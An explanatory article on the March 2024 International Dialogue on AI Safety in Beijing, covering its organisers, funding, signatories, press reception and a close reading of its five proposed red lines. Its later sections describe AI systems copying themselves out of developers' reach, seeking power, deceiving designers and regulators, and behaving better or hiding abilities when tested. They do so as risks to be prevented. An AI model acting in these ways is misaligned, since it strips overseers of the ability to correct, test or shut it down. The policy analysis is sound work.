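# The March 2024 Beijing dialogue on AI safety and its statement on red lines

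## What led to the Beijing meeting?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings where scientists from China and Western countries discuss how advanced artificial intelligence could go catastrophically wrong, and what governments and developers should do about it. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed research institute, hosted the second meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The participants signed a "Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence", which has no legal force. It sets five limits for AI systems, including limits on self-copying and weapons of mass destruction.

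A red line here is a limit on what an AI system may do, or be able to do, that its proponents want to hold whatever the benefit of crossing it. A drug regulator, by contrast, will accept side effects if the drug does enough good. The definition covers abilities as well as actions because a system could have a dangerous ability and never use it. The phrase was already familiar in Chinese politics, where officials have for years spoken of a red line of 1.8 billion mu of farmland (about 120 million hectares), below which the country's cultivated area must not fall.

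The red lines are mainly for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The frontier systems of October 2023, when the dialogues began, are far behind those of 2026. One of the scientists' chief worries about such systems is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Even a system without feelings or malice would be out of control if it pursued a badly chosen goal and had copies of itself on computers its developers could not reach.

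Diplomats call meetings like these Track II, or unofficial, dialogues. Private experts from rival countries talk to one another without authority to commit their governments, as scientists did across the Cold War divide. The experts can raise ideas that officials could not, and the governments can ignore the results. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) called such events a promising way to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and gave organisers advice drawn from the literature on Track II and from their own experience. They had an interest in the subject, since Heide had just helped to set up the first of the dialogues.

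### The host institute

BAAI opened in November 2018 as a non-profit research institute, backed by China's Ministry of Science and Technology and the Beijing city government. Peking University, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and companies including Baidu, Xiaomi and ByteDance took part. Abroad it is probably best known for Wu Dao 2.0, a model it announced in June 2021 with 1.75 trillion parameters (the numbers set during training), ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. The comparison makes Wu Dao look somewhat more impressive than it was, because its design uses only some of the parameters for any one input. BAAI has since released many open models and tools, including the Aquila language models and the BGE models for text search. It also runs a large annual conference, and in June 2023 it held a forum there on AI safety and alignment, with speakers including Sam Altman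 of OpenAI and the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The institute therefore had an interest in AI safety, and contacts in the field, well before it hosted the dialogue. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to it, so a meeting there would presumably be more awkward to arrange now.

### The first dialogue, at Ditchley Park

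Four scientists convened the series, which began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University both hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI and founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) there. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu, is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR).

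FAR.AI, a non-profit that does technical research on AI safety, organised the event with CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation. According to FAR.AI Staff (2023), in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*, the purpose was to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments, and prepare for cooperation against worst-case outcomes "including, but not limited to, human extinction". CHAI's press release from Berkeley, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), has nearly the same sentence without the words about extinction.

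Sources give different dates for the IDAIS-Oxford meeting. Tsinghua AIR, whose dean was one of the convenors, reported a three-day meeting from 18 to 20 October 2023. That fits CHAI's press release of 31 October, which places the event "earlier this month". The organisers' website, IDAIS, and *IDAIS-Oxford Statement (2023)* (2023), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, both give 31 October. That is apparently the day the statement came out, one day before a summit of governments on AI safety opened in England.

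More than 20 scientists and governance experts came to Ditchley, according to Tsinghua AIR, and only some signed the statement. The published list has 19 names. Four of the signatories worked at institutions in China: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and HongJiang Zhang, whom CHAI listed as chairman of BAAI. (Tsinghua AIR called him an adviser to BAAI, and the dialogues' own site now lists him as founding chairman, so he may have been leaving the post.) Through him, BAAI had a link to the dialogues from the start. None of the signatories listed a current job at a company building frontier models. They were mostly academics telling companies and governments what to do, so agreement was easier to reach and required less of them.

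### What the Oxford statement asked for

The signatories first wrote that developers' safety filters were easy to get around and that frontier systems might soon be able to help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. They also saw a serious risk that later systems would escape human control altogether. They added that even AI systems that did what their designers wanted could destabilise existing institutions or strip them of power.

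CHAI published the English and Chinese texts together, but they differ in how strongly they state the risk. In English, the signatories believe that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The Chinese verb is closer to "will". One character in a translation is weak evidence, but this difference is the opposite of what people usually suspect of joint statements, which is that someone has softened the Chinese text for domestic readers.

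Most of the recommendations were about letting governments see what developers were doing. Anyone who created, sold or used a model above a certain level of capability would have to register it, and the rule would also cover open-source copies and derived models. Governments would monitor large data centres and track AI incidents. Independent auditors would examine frontier developers' information security and the safety of their models. Developers would also have to give the authorities their risk assessments and predictions of how their systems would behave in outside tests and after release. Requiring predictions is clever because repeated failures would show that a developer does not understand its own system, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

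The signatories then recommended clear red lines. If a system crossed one, somebody would have to switch it off at once, along with every copy of it, by a method that was both quick and safe. Governments would cooperate to build and maintain the capacity for such shut-downs. Developers would also have to demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction that their systems would not cross the lines, both before release and, for the most advanced models, during training. The Chinese text adds that the aim of this demonstration is to obtain the regulator's approval, which makes the proposal look more like a licensing requirement. Russell drew the same conclusion in the press release, saying that developers who could not show that their approach was safe "cannot build or deploy their systems".

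One difficulty with this is practical. To terminate every copy of a system, somebody has to know where the copies are, which is presumably why the registration rule covers open-source copies. But once a developer has published a model's weights (the file of trained numbers that makes the model work), anybody can download them, and the people most likely to misuse a model are the least likely to register it. The statement contains no remedy for this.

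The proposal also faced a scientific difficulty. The signatories wanted developers to demonstrate that a system would not cross a red line, but they wrote in the same document that adequate safety for advanced AI would require "immense research progress". If the methods did not exist, no developer could supply the demonstration. A strict reading of the proposal would then have halted the most advanced models until the research caught up, while a looser one would have let regulators accept whatever tests were available. The signatories did not choose between these readings, but they did propose funding the missing research. Leading developers would commit at least a third of their AI research and development to safety, and government agencies would fund academic and non-profit work on AI safety and governance in at least the same proportion.

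The Oxford signatories asked for red lines but did not name any. Readers could infer some from the dangers the signatories described, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or escape from human control, but a regulator could not have enforced red lines that had to be inferred. Five months later, the participants in Beijing set out to name specific ones.

### The Safe AI Forum and its money

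The Safe AI Forum (SAIF), which now runs the dialogues, grew out of the Oxford meeting. Its founders, Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, had worked with FAR.AI on that event. Heide had studied Chinese AI policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British think tank, and before that Chinese data and technology policy at several consultancies and institutes, according to FAR.AI's profile *Fynn Heide*. McGurk had led a team of engineers at Meta and worked as a technology consultant at Deloitte, according to FAR.AI's *Conor McGurk*. SAIF's stated purpose, in its *Our mission*, is to drive global coordination that minimises extreme AI risks and spreads the benefits of AI to everyone. It also researches AI governance and advises other non-profits.

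SAIF started in 2023 as a fiscally sponsored project of FAR.AI, which means that it operated under FAR.AI's legal and financial structure. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced on 1 May that SAIF's transition out of FAR.AI was complete, but another FAR.AI page, *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, dates the spin-out to the second half of 2024. Both may be right, since the move began only after SAIF had obtained its own status as a US charity and seems to have taken some months. On either date, SAIF was still part of FAR.AI when the Beijing dialogue took place. The two groups have stayed close, and FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, sits on SAIF's board in a personal capacity.

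Grants from American philanthropy have paid for much of this. The largest sum on public record is $1,167,513, in two grants that Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) recommended for the forum's work on AI policy. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, lists them without a date. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to donors, lists two for 2024, both funded by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. FAR.AI received $580,000 for the Safe AI Forum, and the forum's own legal entity received $500,000 for the dialogues, so that entity could evidently take in money before the end of 2024. The second grant came through a small panel that picks its own recipients and does not take applications (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *Initiative Committee*). The fund lists nothing for the forum in its 2025 or 2026 rounds. The Packard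 Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page lists a grant of $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and one of $150,000 in 2026.

That comes to about $2.7 million. It is unclear how much of this, if any, went to the Beijing meeting, but the Packard money came too late to have funded it.

The organisers state on the IDAIS site that the forum "does not receive funding from any corporate AI labs", and the grants above are consistent with that. The forum has, however, received money from people with a stake in an AI lab. Tallinn led the first large investment round in Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, in 2021, and Moskovitz invested in the same round. Both men have given to AI safety work for many years, so it is hard to see how a meeting of professors could have served their commercial interests.

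### Governments in the winter of 2023–24

The day after the Oxford statement appeared, the British government opened the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the countries attending agreed on the first day to a declaration on the opportunities and risks of AI and the need for joint action on the safety of frontier systems. China and the United States both signed the declaration, which contains no red lines. On 15 November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California and agreed that their governments should hold talks about the risks of advanced AI. The first of those talks took place in Geneva in May 2024, two months after the scientists met in Beijing.

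On 16 January 2024 China's premier, Li Qiang, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI development needed a red line that must not be crossed, and that people must control the machines and not the other way round. There is no evidence that his speech influenced the statement that scientists signed in Beijing less than eight weeks later. A connection is less likely because the Oxford signatories, four of them based in China, had already asked for red lines the previous October. At most, the Chinese participants in Beijing were using a phrase their premier had recently used in public.

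## What happened in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, and who signed?

The second dialogue took place at the Aman Summer Palace, a luxury hotel in north-west Beijing near Tsinghua University, Peking University and BAAI's offices. Most of what is public about the two days comes from the organisers. FAR.AI, which the Safe AI Forum was then part of, published an announcement on 17 March, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), and the IDAIS website has a slightly shorter version.

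On the first day, a Sunday, the scientists described their research agendas in AI safety and discussed what kinds of regulation might work. These talks ended in a statement with five red lines, which concern AI systems that copy or improve themselves, seek power, help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks, or deceive their designers and regulators. The statement also includes a plan for enforcing these limits. Two dozen people could hardly have written it in a day, so the organisers had presumably circulated a draft. There was also time for changes after the meeting. The AGORA database dates IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) to 11 March, but the Financial Times, in *Chinese and western scientists identify ‘red lines’ on AI risks*, reported that the participants issued it in the days after the meeting.

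On the second day the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. FAR.AI names only one of these guests, Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google's business in China and later founded 01.AI, a Beijing company that trained its own language models. His name does not appear in the version on the IDAIS site, and he did not sign the statement. The group discussed existential risks from AI (dangers to humanity's survival or long-term future) and the need for countries to cooperate. According to FAR.AI, the officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement".

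### The officials in the room

Neither version of the organisers' account gives any official's name, rank or ministry, and neither does the Financial Times. This makes it hard to know how much the officials' enthusiasm meant. "Enthusiasm" is the organisers' own description of a private conversation that they had good reason to want to go well, and they quote nobody. Different officials could also have been enthusiastic about different things. A diplomat might have liked the idea of scientists from rival countries agreeing on AI safety in Beijing, but had no opinion on whether developers should have to register their models.

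In a report on 18 March, the Financial Times called the participation of officials "a signal of tacit official endorsement for the forum and its outcomes". Other sites soon reprinted the sentence, including the technology forum Slashdot in *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*.

It is reasonable to infer that the government endorsed the forum itself. Chinese officials normally need a superior's approval to meet foreigners about a sensitive technology, and a state-backed institute was co-hosting this meeting. Somebody in government must have thought it acceptable, and perhaps useful. It is harder to believe that the government endorsed the outcomes. Governments let their people attend unofficial dialogues partly because listening doesn't commit them to anything, and a ministry would need more than an afternoon to take a position on a licensing scheme for advanced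 AI. That Monday was also the closing day of the annual session of China's legislature, the National People's Congress, so the most powerful people in government were presumably busy.

Two weeks later, on 24 March, Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology who had represented China at the Bletchley summit, gave a keynote speech at the China Development Forum, where Chinese officials meet foreign experts and business leaders. According to a summary in AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, Wu said that AI might exceed human abilities in some areas and threaten humanity's common interests, but he only repeated China's existing positions. The summary doesn't mention the scientists' statement, which suggests that the ministry most concerned with AI research was not yet ready to show enthusiasm for the red lines in public, even if officials had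 been enthusiastic about them on 11 March.

### BAAI as co-host

FAR.AI describes the Safe AI Forum as the host and BAAI as its partner, so BAAI is probably best described as a co-host. The forum would have found it difficult to manage without a Chinese partner, because a law in force since 2017 generally requires foreign non-profits with no registered office in China to have one for activities there. BAAI is also a state-backed institute whose invitations carry some official weight, so it was much better placed to invite officials and executives than the forum, a Californian non-profit's project that was less than a year old.

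BAAI also published the statement on its own website. The Chinese title, which Concordia AI translates as "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus", leaves out the red lines and adds the city. Gu (2025), in *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家*, an article for the state-run news site Huanqiu, still used the name in shortened form, as the "Beijing consensus". The short form may confuse English readers, since Western writers have used the phrase since 2004 for China's model of economic development. Gu described the statement as a call for the industry to put a restraining headband on AI, like the enchanted one that keeps the Monkey King obedient in the novel *Journey to the West*.

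Three people associated with BAAI signed: Huang Tiejun, its chairman and a professor of computer science at Peking University; Wang Zhongyuan, its director; and HongJiang Zhang, its founding chairman. FAR.AI's announcement lists Huang as the current chairman, so Zhang had handed over the post by March 2024. Saying that BAAI employed all three would therefore be a slight exaggeration.

### Counting the signatories

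Of the 24 people on the IDAIS list, 13 worked mainly in mainland China and 11 worked elsewhere. Concordia AI also counted 24 that spring.

Two details conflict with the published list of 24 signatories. An IDAIS page on FAR.AI's site marks Conor McGurk, co-founder of the Safe AI Forum, as a Beijing signatory, which would make 25. This looks like a labelling mistake, because the page also marks McGurk as a signatory of the Oxford statement, and the published Oxford list does not include that name either. It is harder to explain why Concordia AI wrote that the signatories included "UK government officials", since nobody on the list worked for the British government. Perhaps some British officials attended but did not sign. Or the organisers may have removed names later, but the list should then have fewer than the 24 names Concordia AI counted, unless others were added.

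Some affiliations and honours on the list also date from after the meeting. Gillian Hadfield now appears under Johns Hopkins University but was at the University of Toronto in March 2024, and Geoffrey Hinton appears as a Nobel laureate but won the prize that October. The table gives people's positions at the time of the meeting.

| | Mainland China (13) | Elsewhere (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and academies | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan, Fu Ying (Tsinghua); Yang Yaodong (Peking University); Yi Zeng (Chinese Academy of Sciences) | Geoffrey Hinton, Gillian Hadfield (Toronto); Yoshua Bengio (Montréal); Stuart Russell, Dawn Song (Berkeley); Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT); Robert Trager, Toby Ord (Oxford); Kwok-Yan Lam (Nanyang, Singapore) |
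| BAAI | HongJiang Zhang, Huang Tiejun, Wang Zhongyuan | none |
| Companies and investment firms | Zhang Peng (Zhipu AI), Li Hang (ByteDance), Tian Tian (RealAI), Edward Tian Suning (China Broadband Capital) | none |
| Organisers of the dialogues | none | Fynn Heide (Safe AI Forum), Adam Gleave (FAR.AI) |

Only four of the 19 people who signed the statement at Ditchley worked in China. All four signed again in Beijing, as did seven of the other 15. Nine of the 13 new signatories also worked in China, bringing the total to 13 of 24. The venue must explain part of this increase, since a busy executive in Beijing can attend a meeting there more easily than one in Oxfordshire. The Chinese majority makes it difficult to dismiss the Beijing statement as a Western document with a few Chinese names attached, which a sceptic could have said about the Ditchley statement.

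The 13 Chinese signatories came from a narrow circle. Four worked at Tsinghua, HongJiang Zhang was a visiting professor there according to Tsinghua AIR, and both Zhipu AI and RealAI grew out of research at the university. Nearly all 13 worked mainly in Beijing. Nobody signed from Alibaba or DeepSeek in Hangzhou, Tencent in Shenzhen, or the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large state-backed institute. The Western scientists were also closely connected; Hadfield-Menell and Gleave had both been Russell's doctoral students at Berkeley. The signatories from outside China came from only four countries, with five at American organisations (if Heide counts as part of FAR.AI), three at Canadian universities, two in Britain and one in Singapore. Nobody came from an institution in continental Europe, Japan, South Korea or India.

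### The scientists

Hinton joined Bengio and Yao in Beijing as the third winner of the Turing Award. He and Bengio received the prize for work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI systems, and he had left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. People pay attention when those who laid the foundations of a technology call for limits on it, and every press report of the meeting listed them first among the participants. Their signatures were not very surprising, because Bengio and Hinton had been warning publicly about advanced AI since the spring of 2023, and Russell had been doing so for much longer.

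Yao has more standing inside China than any of them. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, describe Yao as the country's only Turing Award winner and one of its most outspoken voices abroad on severe AI risks. Yao also runs the "Yao Class" at Tsinghua, an undergraduate programme whose graduates have gone on to some of China's leading AI start-ups and laboratories. Yao also issued such a warning within China, at a large AI conference in Shanghai four months after the Beijing dialogue, comparing advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than people and saying that if we do nothing, "we are going to be eliminated".

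Yi Zeng, who had also signed at Oxford, works on brain-inspired AI and AI ethics. He had briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI in 2023, and he sits on a national committee that helps shape China's AI rules. Several other signatories did technical research related to the red lines. Yang Yaodong leads a group at Peking University on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Hadfield-Menell leads a similar group at MIT, and Song works on computer security and privacy. Ord is a philosopher known for a book on the risk of human extinction.

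### The governance experts

Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, is the signatory who had been closest to power. She is one of the highest-ranking women in that ministry's history. She now leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has held talks on AI and national security with American think tanks for years. According to Singer and colleagues, she led work in 2019 on a set of principles under which AI should be safe and controllable. She is the only signatory whom the IDAIS site lists without a title or employer. That may just be a preference, but it leaves open whom she was speaking for.

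Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Xue chaired the science ministry advisory body that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including a call to keep AI always under human control. Singer and colleagues point out that Chinese academics are often the main channel through which policy ideas reach the leadership. If so, Fu's and Xue's signatures are better evidence of the government's attitude than the presence of unnamed officials. Neither could commit the state to anything, but people with so much to lose from embarrassing it would probably not have signed a statement they expected it to dislike.

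Nobody from the Western side had a comparable position, so the Chinese participants were much better placed to get ideas to governments. Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist who studies how to regulate AI. Trager, a political scientist, directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and works on international agreements on AI. Their expertise is closely related to the enforcement plan, but neither had been a senior official. Lam headed a centre for digital trust at Nanyang Technological University that soon afterwards became Singapore's AI safety institute.

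### The company figures

Four signatories came from business, all of them from China. Zhang Peng is the chief executive of Zhipu AI, which develops the GLM family of language models. Li Hang was head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok and the Doubao chatbot. Both companies were among China's serious developers of large models in 2024. Concordia AI thought the two signatures notable because neither Zhang nor Li had previously expressed major concerns about frontier AI risks.

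A signature is probably more informative when it comes from someone who sells the product in question and had kept quiet until then than from someone who has been saying the same thing for years. But Zhang and Li could have had several reasons for signing. They may have come to worry about frontier AI, and they may also have thought it sensible to sign a document that Fu, Xue, Yao and BAAI's leaders were all signing, at a meeting that government officials attended.

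Tian Tian's company, RealAI, sells products for securing AI systems and detecting fake images and video, so stricter safety rules would presumably have helped its business. Edward Tian Suning is an investor and telecommunications entrepreneur who chairs China Broadband Capital and the software company AsiaInfo. Neither ran a company trying to build the most capable general-purpose models.

### Who did not sign, and what the press made of it

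Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which had the most capable models in March 2024, signed the statement, and neither did anybody from Meta or Microsoft. It is unclear whether the organisers invited them. American companies had reason to stay away from a meeting in Beijing with Chinese officials about advanced AI, since the US government was tightening its controls on the export of AI chips to China. But the Financial Times reported that leading AI companies had met some Chinese experts behind closed doors in the preceding months.

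The absence limited what the statement could do, because its red lines are mainly about the most powerful systems and the people building those systems had not agreed to them. It also made the list of signatories lopsided, since some of the Chinese signatories ran companies and laboratories while the Western ones mostly studied what such companies do. A Chinese executive could fairly have asked why an American counterpart had not signed too.

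People who think the danger is exaggerated were also missing. DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development 'red lines'* (2024) pointed to Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but had called the idea of AI as an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". Ord, who attended, said afterwards that there had been "remarkable agreement" about AI safety and the lines humanity must never cross, as reported in Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* (2024). Some of that agreement must come from who was invited. Most of the participants already took extreme risks seriously, and they were unlikely to disagree about whether an AI system should help to build a bioweapon. Their agreement is still informative because it crossed the national divide, where an outsider might have expected disagreement.

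Reports that month focused on the divide. The Financial Times and Silicon UK both put the Cold War comparison near the top, quoting the signatories' sentence about how scientists and governments had helped avert nuclear catastrophe in that period. Bengio told the Financial Times that the red lines had been a core focus of the discussion and that governments around the world should impose them. Neither report includes a critic of the proposal.

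DailyAI was the sceptical outlet. Its writer, Eugene van der Watt, thought the red lines sounded like good ideas but suspected that AI had already crossed some of them or was about to. Van der Watt wondered how soon a coding tool such as Devin, released that month, would be able to copy or improve itself, and doubted that China and Western powers were holding back from using AI for weapons and cyberattacks. Van der Watt also cited Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, which had told some users to worship it, as a case of power-seeking. This example is weaker, because a chatbot that writes strange sentences has not taken any action to increase its power. Van der Watt ended by predicting that the lines would probably be crossed.

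### What a signature committed anyone to

The statement commits its signatories to very little, legally or otherwise. In the English text they write that "we should" register models, build international institutions and develop tests, where "we" seems to mean governments or humanity in general. They write "we will" only once, to make their only promise, which is to build on the list of red lines at future dialogues. The statement sets no deadline for companies, no reporting duty, and no procedure for cases where a signatory's own model crosses a line. AGORA lists the statement as "enacted" on 11 March 2024, but this is a database category and doesn't mean that the statement became a rule.

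Concordia AI also concluded that Zhipu AI and ByteDance were not committing themselves to any concrete safety measures, because the statement lacked binding requirements. The companies themselves may not have signed at all. The list gives people's names with their employers underneath, as open letters usually do. Li, as a head of research, could not have bound ByteDance. Zhang Peng, as chief executive, could have changed what Zhipu AI did immediately, but the statement did not require him to.

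The signatories called on AI developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, as the Oxford signatories had, and to bear the burden of showing that their systems would not cross the red lines. These demands applied to Zhipu AI and ByteDance, the employers of Zhang and Li, and would have been expensive for both companies. This gives outsiders modest leverage, because they can ask Zhang or Li what share of the company's budget goes to safety, and neither can reply that they never agreed with the one-third figure.

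Remarks by one signatory later that month suggest that people did not read every line of the statement as a personal pledge. At a round table that a Chinese media platform published on 26 March, HongJiang Zhang said that at least 10 or 15 per cent of AI research and development spending should go to safety and security. Zhang cited the possibility of human extinction and said that, by comparison, makers of nuclear power equipment spend 95 per cent of their research costs on safety. Someone who expected companies to spend a third would be unlikely to start by asking for less than half of that, although Zhang's "at least 10 or 15 per cent" does not strictly contradict the statement's "at least a third". Concordia AI noticed the gap but was still encouraged, because this seemed to be the first time Zhang had publicly asked for any minimum.

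Zhang also told the China Development Forum that AI must not cross certain red lines and that governments and scientists needed to cooperate more to prevent this. In an interview on 19 March, Xue Lan similarly proposed that countries agree on international "bottom lines" for AI because they share an obvious interest in not losing control of it. Xue compared these to global civil aviation safety rules and thought each country could deal with more ordinary risks by itself. Concordia AI judged that Zhang's and Xue's remarks were probably the strongest public statements on AI safety either had made. The dialogue may have encouraged them to speak out, or the organisers may have invited them because they were already coming to hold these views.

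## What do the five red lines forbid?

In the English text from IDAIS, the five red lines take up six sentences, or about 120 words. The signatories called the list "non-exhaustive", so leaving something out did not mean they approved of it. Three of the lines concern what an AI system is able to do, whether or not it ever does it. The line on power seeking concerns actions, and the line on weapons concerns how AI systems affect what people can do.

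| Red line | Operative words | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" | Capability |
| Power seeking | "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence" | Action |
| Assisting weapon development | "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction" | Effect on people |
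| Cyberattacks | "able to autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | Capability |
| Deception | "able to consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" whether it could or would cross the other four lines | Capability |

The signatories did not define their terms, apart from one sentence on what counts as replication, so the scope of each line depends on the ordinary meaning of a few words.

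### Copying and self-improvement

The replication line is meant to prevent loss of control, since nobody can shut down a system whose copies are out of reach. Self-improvement raises a related worry, because developers can learn little from safety tests on one system about the stronger system it might turn itself into. The signatories added that the line covers new systems of "similar or greater abilities" as well as exact copies. It would therefore apply to an AI system that trained a more capable successor, even if the two shared no code, but apparently not to one that trained a weaker model.

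"Explicit human approval and assistance" most naturally means that a system needs both. If a company's managers approve, in writing, a process in which an AI system retrains itself every night with no person involved, they have approved it but nobody has assisted, so the process crosses the line. On this reading, the line rules out fully automated AI research even where the company wants it. The company could reply that whoever set up the process assisted it, and the signatories did not specify how much help is enough.

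The words "able to" are harder to interpret. Approval can make an act of copying legitimate, but it doesn't change what the system could have done without approval. Suppose a system could start a copy of itself if it had a certain password. If passwords and locked-down servers count as part of the "AI system", good security is enough to comply with the red line. If only the underlying model counts, the model must lack the skill to copy itself, however good the security is. The signatories wrote "system" and not "model", which slightly favours the more lenient reading. Developers would much prefer that reading, because copying files is one of the easiest things for a coding model to do.

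The replication line is also the only one without a word such as "substantially" or "serious" to exclude small cases. A program that keeps notes on its mistakes and does slightly better the next day has in a sense improved itself, so the wording covers it, though presumably nobody at the dialogue wanted to ban that.

### Power seeking

AI safety researchers have long argued that money, computing power and access to other machines are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system might gather them without being asked. It would then be harder to correct or shut down. The power-seeking line addresses this worry, and what it forbids depends almost entirely on the meaning of "unduly".

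Any useful AI agent has some power, such as permission to spend money or change files. Few people would object if an agent asked for a larger computing budget and got it, but most would object if it gave itself administrator rights. An obvious test is whether someone with the authority to approve the change agreed to it. The signatories did not write this test into the red line, and a system might obtain agreement with a misleading argument. The test helps even less with influence, because a chatbot that millions of people consult about politics has a lot of influence that nobody formally granted and that it may never have acted to obtain.

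The power-seeking line covers only power gained by the AI system itself. It does not apply when a general uses AI to plan a coup or a government uses it to watch a whole population, because the power goes to people. None of the other four lines clearly covers these cases either.

### Help with weapons

The weapons line is the one most clearly about misuse by people. Applying it requires comparing what a person can do with the AI system to what the same person could do with only textbooks, search engines and colleagues. A student with no training might learn a great deal from a chatbot and still be far from able to make a weapon, while an experienced virologist might need only one missing step. The student's ability has increased more, but the virologist is more dangerous, and the word "substantially" in the red line could refer to either the increase or the danger.

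Stuart Russell, who signed the Beijing statement, later admitted that a limit like this is hard to define. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), he and eight other members of a council on AI discussed nine possible limits, including one on advice about weapons of mass destruction. They wrote that what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge.

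The word "design" does not cover making a weapon, which is often harder than designing one. The signatories partly covered this by adding that no AI system should substantially increase the ability to violate the biological or chemical weapons convention. Those treaties ban developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. But the red line adds nothing similar for nuclear weapons, so read literally, it does not cover help with enriching uranium.

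The line is very broad in another respect. "Actors" presumably includes governments, so read literally, the line forbids any AI system from substantially helping the American and Chinese laboratories that design nuclear weapons. The World Economic Forum version avoids this by mentioning only "malicious actors". The Beijing signatories probably did not intend to take AI away from their own countries' weapons scientists, although some might have accepted that. AI Safety in China reported that one signatory, Xue Lan, called for a ban on military uses of AI in an interview the following week.

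### Cyberattacks

The cyberattack red line covers only attacks that an AI system can execute "autonomously". A system that could do this could hit far more targets than a gang of human hackers, and at any hour. The line leaves out a system that helps a human hacker one step at a time, even if the victim loses just as much money. It is less clear whether the line applies when a person picks the target and the system does the rest. Most people would probably call that autonomous, but a developer could argue that a person had ordered the attack.

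The signatories did not say how large "serious financial losses" must be or whose losses count. A loss of £50,000 would close many small shops but would be trivial for a large bank. "Equivalent harm" presumably covers an attack that shuts down a hospital, but someone would have to decide how much financial loss a cancelled operation is equivalent to.

The line also has no exception for attacks with permission. Companies pay security testers to break into their networks to find weak points before criminals do. An AI system that was very good at this work would probably have the forbidden ability, even if it only ever worked for the networks' owners. The World Economic Forum's equivalent limit is on "unauthorized system access", which is easier to apply because it depends on permission and needs no estimate of the damage. But it would not stop a developer from building a system that could attack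 a bank, as long as the system hadn't done so.

### Deception

The deception line protects people's ability to find out what an AI system is able and likely to do, which they need to know to enforce the other four lines. Its wording doesn't mention lying or intent. A system crosses the line if it can cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand it, so a regulator would not have to prove intent. But a merely erratic system might also cross the line by confusing the people who test it.

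Some word like "consistently" was necessary, because any system will sometimes mislead its testers by accident, but it may still be the wrong word. A system might hide its abilities in only one test out of a hundred, but that could be the most important test, the one that decides whether the company can release it.

The deception line applies only when a system misleads its designers or regulators about crossing one of the other four lines. A chatbot that lies to customers about a refund does not cross it. The phrase "likelihood or capability" covers tendencies as well as skills, so a system that everyone knows can copy itself may still cross the line if it misleads its developers into believing it never would.

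### Why the kind of limit matters for testing

Developers can test for a capability before they release a system. They can give it an empty server and instruct it to copy itself there, or build a mock bank for it to attack. If it succeeds, it has the capability. A failure proves less, because the testers may have used the wrong instructions or tools, and a more skilful user might succeed later. Limits on capability are also strict, because a system that has a forbidden skill is over the line even if it behaves well and never uses it.

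An action such as power seeking may appear only when a system is in use. Testers can give a system chances to gain power, but they cannot think of every situation where it might do so, and some systems may behave better when they detect signs of a test. Somebody therefore has to keep monitoring systems after release, when harm may be the first evidence that one has crossed a red line. The World Economic Forum article by Russell and others suggested combining requirements before release with penalties afterwards, in a mix that depends on how severe the harm is and how feasible it is to prevent.

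Testers need volunteers to measure how much an AI system helps people make weapons. They could give some volunteers the system and others only the internet, set both groups a harmless task that resembles one step in making a weapon, and compare the results. Because the test has to stop well short of a real weapon, part of the answer will always be a guess. If the information later becomes easy to find elsewhere, the same system adds less to what people can do and might no longer cross the red line.

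Deception is also a capability, but it is hard to test for because a system that can deceive its testers may also be able to hide that ability from them. As a partial solution, one team can give a model a known ability and train it to hide that ability, while a second team tries to find it. This shows how easily a model could fool the testing methods, but not whether the next model tested is doing so.

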